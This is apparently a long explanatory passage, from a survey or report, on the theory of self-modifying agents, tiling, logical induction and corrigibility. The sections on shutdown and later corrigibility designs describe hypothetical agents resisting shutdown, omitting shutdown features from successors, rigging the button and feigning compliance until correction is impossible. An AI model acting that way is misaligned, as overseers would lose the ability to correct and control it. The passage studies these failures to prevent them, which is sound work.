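Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with turning this into a requirement called the Vingean principle. An agent should be able to trust its successor by reasoning about the successor's general properties, without knowing in advance what it will do. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he couldn't write realistically about characters much more intelligent than himself.

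Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to meet the requirement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a draft that MIRI published in 2013. An agent tiles if it is willing to build a successor of its own kind, which is willing to build another, and so on, like tiles covering a floor. Their agents reason by formal proof. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, such an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes that hard to prove.

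Let T be a consistent formal system with clearly specified axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for reasoning about whole numbers, is an example. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical statement that a proof of φ in T exists. Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if T can prove that a proof of φ in T implies φ, then T can already prove φ itself. For example, suppose φ is the statement that the trillionth digit of π is 7. T can prove that a proof of φ implies φ only if the digit is 7, even though this assumption seems harmless.

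The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proved □φ → φ but not φ. Since T doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" as an axiom gives a consistent new system. The new system proves □φ → φ and also that φ is false, so it proves that T has no proof of φ. This is equivalent to the new system being consistent, so the new system would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

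In the simplest of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's models, an agent takes an action only after proving in a formal system T that the action will achieve its goal G. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in T.

1. The agent reads the successor's program and proves that the successor will take an action b only if it has found a proof that b leads to G. In symbols, (the successor does b) → □(b → G).
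2. Before it can build the successor, the agent has to prove that the successor's actions will achieve the goal, or (the successor does b) → G.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs □(b → G) → (b → G). This says that if a proof in T shows that b leads to G, then b really does lead to G.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves b → G.

The agent can therefore approve the successor in this way only if it could itself have proved that each of the successor's possible actions is safe, which removes most of the reason for building a cleverer successor. The agent can't solve this by adding an axiom to T that everything T proves is true. That axiom would imply that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove that 0 = 1.

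Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The builder can't prove by this route that its successor is safe, although the successor may well be safe and may share the builder's goal and standards of proof.

The simplest workaround is for each agent to use a stronger system than its successor. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, then T₁ is T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀, because the step that Löb's theorem blocked is now one of its axioms. But the successor can't approve another agent that reasons in T₀, because T₀ lacks those axioms.

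An agent that begins with T₁₀₀ can thus have a hundred generations of descendants, the last of which cannot trust a successor. Each generation has a weaker logic than the one before, even though it was built to be more capable. Starting at a higher level only postpones the last generation. An AI that started at level 3,600 and replaced itself once a second would reach the lowest level in an hour.

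Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described technical ways to avoid this decline. Benya Fallenstein developed one that adds an unspecified whole number κ to arithmetic, along with axioms saying that, if κ is greater than zero, anything the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Every generation can use the same system because the countdown applies to κ, whose value is never fixed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered such constructions only a partial answer. Their extension to agents that reason with probabilities was very crude, and they left open how those agents should decide whether to modify themselves.

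James Payor later found a result related to Löb's theorem, and Abram Demski compared the two in a November 2025 post. If T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T ⊢ φ. Since φ implies □φ → φ, a proof of φ can be turned into a proof of □φ → φ. Together with the premise, this means that T proves □φ → φ. T therefore also proves □(□φ → φ), and the premise then gives φ.

Payor's lemma can be used to prove that a group of agents will cooperate. Suppose that each member will act once it can prove the statement "if there is a proof that we will all act, then we will all act". The lemma, with "we will all act" as φ, implies that they all act. But this result applies to agents that already follow a suitable rule and can reason about each other's programs. It doesn't show that a much cleverer successor will choose actions that achieve its builder's goal.

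### Reflective oracles and probability

Demski and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't prove that agents who reason with probabilities tile. Self-reference can also cause problems for probabilities, so before proving that, theorists had to show that an agent could hold sensible beliefs about agents like itself.

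Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano took one approach in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a given program, which may toss coins as it runs, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. The programs can consult the same oracle. This seems to lead to a paradox, because a program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers.

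A reflective oracle answers correctly when the probability is above or below p, and may answer at random when it is exactly p. The awkward program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that such oracles exist. Agents with such an oracle can reason about a world containing other agents as powerful as themselves. If each agent chooses the best response to the others, they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

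No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, so no real machine can implement these agents. The agents also all have the same oracle, so the result shows that agents of equal power can model one another without contradiction. It doesn't cover the harder case, in which a successor can work out things its builder can't.

### Logical induction

Probability theory is poorly suited to that problem because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2 without doing any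 calculation. A bounded agent can't be sure of such claims without calculating, so it can't know in advance what a longer calculation by its future self will conclude.

The same researchers had published the full theory a year earlier, in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a 50% probability that day. A theorem prover running in the background gradually settles which sentences are true.

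A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell at the current prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. The central theorem is that a logical inductor exists for any theorem prover, and the proof includes an algorithm for computing its prices.

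This one condition makes a logical inductor reason well in many respects, because a predictable mistake would give some trader a way to make money. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging up and down forever, a trader could make unlimited money by buying when it was low and selling when it was high, so the price must settle.

Similarly, suppose an efficient program lists an endless series of true theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. The inductor learns to give the nth theorem a probability close to 1 by day n, however long the theorem prover will take to confirm it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of Ramanujan's unproved formulas, Hardy starts believing new ones before he has worked through a proof.

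A logical inductor can come to trust a formal system in the same way. It never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it gives on day n to "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1, provided arithmetic is consistent. It can also learn to trust a stronger system than its own up to any such length, which an agent relying on proof in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model could not do. An algorithm that assumed consistency until it saw a contradiction would also have these two properties, but a logical inductor learns to recognise inconsistent systems before the theorem prover reaches the contradiction.

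The inductor's trust in itself takes more care to state. One theorem says that it expects no net change in its beliefs. If f(n) is a later day, then

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)],

where Pₙ is the probability on day n, Eₙ is the expectation on day n, and the difference between the two sides vanishes as n grows. This isn't enough for trust. A reasoner that is now 50% sure of a claim might expect its future self to discover the truth and then firmly believe the opposite. Its expected future probability would still be 50%.

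The self-trust theorem excludes that sort of madness. Roughly, it says

P_now(φ given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If the inductor learns that it will later assign a claim a probability above 95%, it assigns the claim a probability of at least about 95% now, even if the probability it assigned before was low. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from a shortfall that vanishes in the long run".

Taken literally, however, the rough version is false. Consider the sentence "on day f(n), my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the inductor learns that the later probability will be 0.5 or more, it can conclude that the sentence is false, and its present probability should be close to 0. The real theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition with a weight w. The weight is 0 if the later probability is at most p, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 when the later probability is p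 + δ, for some small δ. The theorem is then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · w] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[w],

where 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The weight gives the present inductor only a slightly blurred view of its later belief, so it can't use the exact number to outsmart its future self on paradoxical sentences. Reflective oracles avoid paradox in a similar way, by answering at random exactly at the threshold.

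*Logical Induction* proves that every logical inductor comes to trust the beliefs of its later self, which has thought for longer, about any list of sentences that an efficient program can write out. The proof puts no useful limit on how long the inductor takes to become trustworthy. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. A logical inductor therefore has no goal to preserve. An agent that builds a successor also needs to trust what the successor will do with its beliefs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

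### Trust between successive decisions

Demski and colleagues study agents that do make decisions. They say that one decision-maker trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They always specify which modifications are possible. An agent's properties tile if its earlier selves trust its later selves. A property rarely tiles alone. For example, if the argument that an agent will keep its goal relies on how the agent makes decisions, the agent must also keep making decisions that way.

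An agent can want to change how it makes decisions while keeping the same goal. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor of the agent, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying just costs the agent $10.

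Under most decision theories, the agent refuses at that point. An agent that follows one of them and sees the situation coming would rather rewrite itself beforehand as an agent that pays. It still wants money after the rewrite, but its decision procedure has changed, so the procedure doesn't tile. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance, judging by its original beliefs, so it pays the $10 without needing to rewrite itself.

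Demski and colleagues first consider an updateless agent that chooses its entire policy in a single step. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it leads to. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, and by assumption is just as good. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying. The agent has settled everything at the start, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. No realistic agent could plan its response to every possible situation in advance.

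In Dai's original version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time. This is more realistic, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button on two occasions and forgets the first before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it will press green on the other occasion with probability q, then pressing green is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars. It will press red whenever q is below one third, and would be better off if it could rewrite itself to press green both times. Any tiling theorem for this agent has to exclude such cases.

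The paper's main theorem does so with five assumptions. Simplified a little, they are:

- A self-modification changes the agent's response to just one other observation, and can't force further self-modifications.
- Rewriting a response is worth as much as acting the same way outwardly and having had that response all along.
- The agent expects that the action it picks for one situation will also be the best choice when it considers both situations together.
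- It is certain that its other selves follow the same decision rule.
- When it considers "whichever action turns out best" for another situation, it expects at least as much utility as from the best particular action it could name.

From these, Demski and colleagues prove that no self-modifying action has a higher expected utility than the best action that leaves the agent as it is. The agent needs to know how it will decide later but not what it will do, so in this respect the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. The theorem allows ties, so the agent may still modify itself when it expects to lose nothing by it.

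The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it nearly violates the principle they wanted to satisfy. The proof also assumes that the agent has accurate expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe and describe all of their results as mathematical sketches.

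Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience* shows how to relax the strongest assumption. The proof uses it only once, so if the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, no self-modification can look better by more than ε. An agent that learned to judge its future choices more accurately could therefore approach tiling. But the error has to shrink towards zero for all possible self-modifications together, and the relaxed theorem doesn't guarantee this.

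Logical induction describes a reasoner whose judgement improves as it thinks longer, so combining it with updateless decision theory is an obvious next step, but nobody has yet made the combination work. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to think, so acting on them could be disastrous.

Demski and colleagues hope that the agent could learn when to act on its later beliefs instead. They modify counterfactual mugging so that the coin may be biased and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega's prediction takes those particular tosses into account, an updateless agent should use them too. If the probability of heads is h, it should pay when 100(1 − h) is greater than 10h, or when h is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent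 should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

One answer is to treat the agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation. However, a sentence listing all those beliefs is far longer than any the inductor has given a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a version of logical induction that solves this problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further consistency conditions on the agent's beliefs, this version would lead to a better tiling theorem, but they expect that even this theorem would be "woefully unrealistic".

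## Do those proofs still apply as the agent becomes more capable?

The goal-preservation theorem describes an agent that always picks the best action, never replaces the concepts in which its goal is written, and rewrites itself only through a separate set of actions. No real AI meets these conditions exactly. As an AI becomes more capable, it could come closer to meeting one condition while moving further from another.

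### Agents that make mistakes

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves that an agent that nearly always chooses well can still fail to preserve its goal and lose everything. The paper uses Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification but lets the agent make small errors. The agent gets between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step, discounted by a factor of γ for each step of delay, so its total utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

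An ε-optimiser is an agent whose chosen action is worth at most ε less than the best one. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the largest total is 10, and ε is 0.1. This agent might adopt a policy that behaves perfectly for 44 steps and then earns nothing. When the agent chooses the policy, the later loss lowers the policy's value by only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is less than ε. Measured from step 45, however, the agent loses all the utility it could still have earned.

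In general, the expected loss by step t is at most the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ). A loss of δ at step t is worth γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, and the agent gives up at most ε at the start, so δ can't exceed ε/γᵗ⁻¹. Tětek and colleagues also constructed agents that come within a factor of γ of this limit. An agent that made errors of the same size in every situation but couldn't rewrite itself would never lose more than ε.

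The same margin allows rare disasters. With these numbers, the agent might accept a rewrite that makes it useless after an observation that has a 1% probability, because the expected loss is only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. Tests that never produced that observation would not reveal the problem.

Mistaken knowledge does less harm. Tětek and colleagues studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about what they will observe, or too strong a preference for early rewards. These agents lose some utility, but the loss doesn't grow, because they never accept a rewrite that looks worse to them. The table gives the limits on this loss for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, where the most an agent can lose is 10.

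| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

If an AI's choices improve as it becomes more capable, ε shrinks and the theorem fits it better, but only slowly. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 postpones the possible collapse only from step 45 to step 67. The gain is larger for a more patient agent. If γ is 0.99, making ε ten times smaller delays the possible collapse by about 229 steps.

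These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that no operator can correct it. The later losses matter little if the designers really care less about the distant future, but a great deal if they added discounting only because long-range planning was too hard to compute. An agent that knew it made mistakes might be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but it could also make mistakes in deciding whether to.

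### Checking a rewrite before accepting it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that no program can perfectly check whether a rewrite is an improvement, which limits the obvious protection of checking every rewrite before the agent adopts it. In the paper's simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and the agent's present program outputs 0. For any checker that always gives an answer, someone can write a candidate program that runs the checker on the candidate's own code, then outputs 0 if the checker approves it and 1 if the checker rejects it. The checker must therefore either approve a program that is no improvement or reject one that is.

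Extra computing power doesn't help, because the argument applies to every checker that eventually stops. A checker can still be safe if it rejects whatever it can't verify, but it will then miss some improvements. Moser and colleagues show that a checker can avoid both unsafe approvals and missed improvements if it judges a limited list of candidates by a test of limited length. The guarantee then covers only the test score, and they construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true score falls.

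*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) allows a small total chance of error and spreads it over all future updates. For example, a developer might allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the first update, 1.25% for the next, and so on, halving each time. The chance of ever accepting a bad update then stays below 5%, however many the agent considers. The method requires valid statistical tests and a fixed measure of improvement, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find any improvements.

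An agent's growth can also damage its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider an agent that can rewrite itself to increase the capacity of its models, roughly the range of patterns they can fit. If capacity can grow without limit, rewrites that each raise the agent's utility can leave it unable to learn tasks it could have learned before. A fixed cap on capacity prevents this. The result concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data, a stricter standard than most practical learning has to meet.

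### Goals written in old concepts

As an agent's judgement improves, it comes closer to the perfect chooser in the theorem, but its concepts can also become less fixed as it gets better at learning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

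In his small example, an agent is in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc translates the goal by matching each new square to one or more old squares, with probabilities. He looks for the matching that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible, both in how the agent moves and in what it sees. A new square is then worth the average value of the old squares it matches. In the matching he found by computer search, the two new ends matched the old ends almost perfectly, and the squares beside them matched their old counterparts. The new middle square matched each of the two old middle squares with about equal probability.

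The right end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other square is worth 0, as most people would expect. But suppose the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. That square was third from the left and second from the right, which are different squares in the longer corridor. De Blanc's matching would give a value of 1 to the square second from the right and about 0.5 to the middle one. Someone who had meant "third from the left" would want the middle square, and the original goal doesn't show which square its author meant.

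De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. Designers could avoid translation by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes, since a new theory of the world doesn't change the list of possible observations. The utility functions in the goal-preservation theorem are of this kind, since they score histories of actions and observations. However, people usually want an AI to change the world, and observations are only a proxy for that, so an agent with an observation-based goal might tamper with its sensors.

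### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* which concepts are certain to survive a change of ontology. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a latent variable, something the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. Alice could be a person and Bob an AI, or they could be the same AI before and after it learns a better theory.

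The theorem has three conditions:

- Agreement: Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: each agent's latent variable explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once the agent knows its value, learning X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: Alice could work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets the mediation and redundancy conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is an approximate example. Two separated parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so someone can measure it in either part. Once the temperature is known, the exact positions of the molecules in one part reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

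Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Λ is a natural latent, anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out Λ. Each observable carries the information in Λ, and Bob's variable accounts for everything the observables share, so it must contain that information too. They also proved that no weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, and Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each observable determines Λ.

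The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

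Natural latents don't always exist. If two switches are each on half the time and agree 90% of the time, they are related, but you can't tell for certain whether one is on by looking at the other, so no variable can meet both conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect that many kinds of mind would use natural latents where they exist, but haven't proved this. They also haven't shown that human welfare or corrigibility is a natural latent.

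Whether greater capability helps depends on what the AI learns. If its old predictions about X₁ and X₂ were right, a better theory should match them, just as general relativity matches Newton's theory for slow objects in weak gravity. But the theorem doesn't cover cases where the new theory corrects the old predictions. De Blanc's two models differ on how many steps it takes to cross the corridor, so they fail the agreement condition for any observations that depend on its length. Even where a translation exists, somebody has to find it and get the AI to keep valuing the translated concept.

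### Agents that are part of the world

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. A real AI, however, runs on hardware that other things in the world can alter or destroy.

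*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI also can't represent a world that contains itself, because no computer can carry out its calculations exactly. For the same reason, it can't represent a world that contains other agents like it.

Wyeth and Hutter studied a simple repair called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. They tested it on an environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and gets that number as its reward. A person would soon notice the pattern. But Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some endless sequences of choices, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of rewards shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem.

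The sequences are adversarial, and no computer program could generate them, so joint AIXI might never choose them. Wyeth and Hutter also found that rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any environment that has no randomness. They don't know whether this works for random environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that joint AIXI's own interactions with the world may still fall outside the possibilities it considers.

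Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that let agents of equal power model one another. This agent can consider worlds that contain itself, and a computer could approximate it better and better over time. *From AGI to ASI* reports that a more recent extension of the theory also allows worlds with other agents of the same kind. But the reflective version still has unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat its own improvement. AIXI already has more computing power than any machine could have, so raw capability doesn't solve these problems.

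Self-modification is also harder to define when an agent is part of the world. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who study embedded agency, point out that a real agent has no clear boundary with its environment. Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification may be undefined in that setting. An AI could change itself by exploiting a bug, persuading its operators to retrain it or influencing the design of the next model. A more capable AI would have more of these indirect ways to change itself, so the goal-preservation theorem's separate list of rewrites would describe it less well.

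### Shutdown and successors

The assumption that matters most to the operators, that an AI which accepts correction now will continue to accept it, may be the hardest to secure. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied this problem using an imaginary agent with a shutdown button. The agent was meant to shut down when someone pressed the button, have no reason to prevent or cause the pressing, build only successors that also obeyed the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

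The agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and then acts again. Let N be the utility function for its normal goal and S the one that rewards shutting down. The simplest design uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. The agent will try to stop people from pressing the button if the reward in S is too small, and may misbehave in order to be shut down if the reward is too large.

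Soares and colleagues balanced the two with a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, called utility indifference. When somebody presses the button, the agent gets S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action:

f(a) = E[N given no press, a] − E[S given a press, a].

The expected utility is now the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent will shut down on request, and it won't give up even a little utility to make a press more or less likely.

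The same correction removes any reason for the agent to build obedient successors. Suppose the agent is writing software for a crane. Without a shutdown feature, the project is worth 10 under the normal goal. Adding the feature takes a little effort and reduces this to 9.99. If somebody presses the button, S is 0 if the crane stops and −1,000 if it keeps moving.

| Crane software | N if nobody presses | S if somebody presses | Correction | Total after a press |
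|---|---|---|---|---|
| With shutdown feature | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Without it | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The correction fully offsets the agent's loss from the damage the crane does, so the agent leaves the feature out to save 0.01. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so no matter how small the saving or how great the damage. This gap becomes more serious as the agent becomes more capable, because an AI that can write software and design other AIs has more chances to leave the mechanism out.

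The agent can also exploit the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected value is 5 if it doesn't interfere. The agent might build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press rises to 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount when the arm presses the button.

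### Later designs for corrigible agents

Elliott Thornley later proved a more general theorem about shutdown, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad responds that what an agent wants can depend on what someone has asked of it, as when a dog wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals, including human welfare, which would give it reasons to accept shutdown before it caused a catastrophe. These are fair objections to the claim that nearly every capable agent would resist shutdown, but they don't explain how to give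 an agent such preferences.

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lets the agent refuse any correction without penalty but rewards it for accepting. The agent cares only about the reward for its present action. That reward is the value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them.

Hudson's example is an agent that tries to reach a target but may get a shutdown request on the way. It can take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, requests come half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

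| Action | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block requests first, then refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Block requests first, then accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes directly and accepts requests. Hudson proved that the method works for any goal that doesn't include keeping itself unchanged, with no loss of performance until a correction arrives. The method also penalizes every action that creates a successor without the same property. But the theorem assumes that the designers already know which actions those are, and a more capable AI might find ways of creating successors that they never thought to list.

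In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses five utility functions instead of one. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Each is weighted heavily enough that the ones below it can't outweigh it. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits for human approval when it can, and extends the guarantee to agents that create copies of themselves.

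The single-round theorem also covers utility functions the AI has learned imperfectly, if the total error is small for every possible course of events. Wentworth's guarantee for proxies needed the same condition. Testing on samples can't establish it, and a capability gain could bring about courses of events that nobody had sampled. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, after an attacker has modified it, will ever stop being corrigible. This can be checked only over a limited period.

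In a series that begins with *0. CAST* (short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target"), MIRI researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding aim is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. The AI would have no other goal that shutdown could frustrate. It would also have a reason to build correctable successors, because otherwise those people would lose control.

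Harms tried to define this aim mathematically as a kind of power. Let f(w, v) be the outcome when a person has values w but acts on values v, and let v(…) be how good an outcome is according to v. With v and w drawn at random, a simplified version of his formula is

power = E[v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w))].

Harms meant the formula to reward an AI for making outcomes depend on what the person does. About a year later, he realised that an AI can raise the score by making f(w, w) as bad as possible, which means ruining the world whenever people act on their own values, as they normally do. If v and w happen to be the same, the two terms cancel, so the AI receives no penalty. Harms discarded the formula. None of the other researchers who read his work had noticed the problem, though he knew of no colleague at MIRI who had seriously checked the mathematics.

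Harms also became less confident that developers could start with a roughly corrigible AI and improve it step by step. Two AIs can behave almost equally well while differing greatly inside, so the last improvement might require a completely new design. And as developers fix the faults they can see, they may remove the warning signs before they remove the underlying problem. Harms thinks they would need a good theory of minds to know what else to look for. He still considers corrigibility the most promising target.

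### Preserving the wrong goal

Harms's proposal would turn goal preservation into an advantage, since an AI that wanted people to be able to correct it would want to keep that goal. But the proofs apply equally to an agent with a mistaken goal, which would keep that goal too. Soares and colleagues add that such an agent would still have a reason to resist correction even if it understood perfectly which goal its programmers had intended, and that it might act as they intended until they could no longer correct it.

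In Tětek and colleagues' work, an agent with a slightly wrong utility function likewise has no reason to correct the error. If an AI's choices became closer to perfect as its capabilities grew, it would get better at preserving whatever goal it had by then.

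## Does tuned behaviour fail when capabilities grow?

The theorems about agents that keep their goals may stop describing an AI as it becomes more capable. That favours tuned behaviour only if tuned behaviour lasts better. People who doubt that it will last often run together three different failures:

- Gradual drift: an AI's conduct changes a little with each round of training or each new model.
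- Failure in new situations: an AI misbehaves because it meets something unlike its training, although it is no more capable than before.
- A sudden break: conduct that used to be reliable fails because the AI has become more capable. Soares predicts this in the sharp left turn.

Drift and failure in new situations can both happen to an AI whose abilities never change, so neither proves that a gain in ability would make tuned behaviour fail.

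### The dispute about evolution

Soares's main example of a sudden break is human evolution, in which people's skills grew quickly while their goals diverged from genetic fitness. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI training. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn dies with them. They pass on their genes, which evolution changes slowly. Humans got around this limit by teaching the next generation what they knew.

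Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their descendants. This assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment in that time.

AI developers have no such waste to eliminate, because they use most of their computing power to train one large network, which keeps what it learns. Pope says that to repeat evolution's jump, a developer would have to place a learner inside a much slower training process, give the learner billions of times more optimisation than the outer process gets, and leave it unsupervised.

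Pope also denies that evolution shows a goal failing to carry over to new surroundings, because a modern brain learns from birth in the modern world. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like the results of two separate training runs than like one person trained on the ancient savannah and then released into a city.

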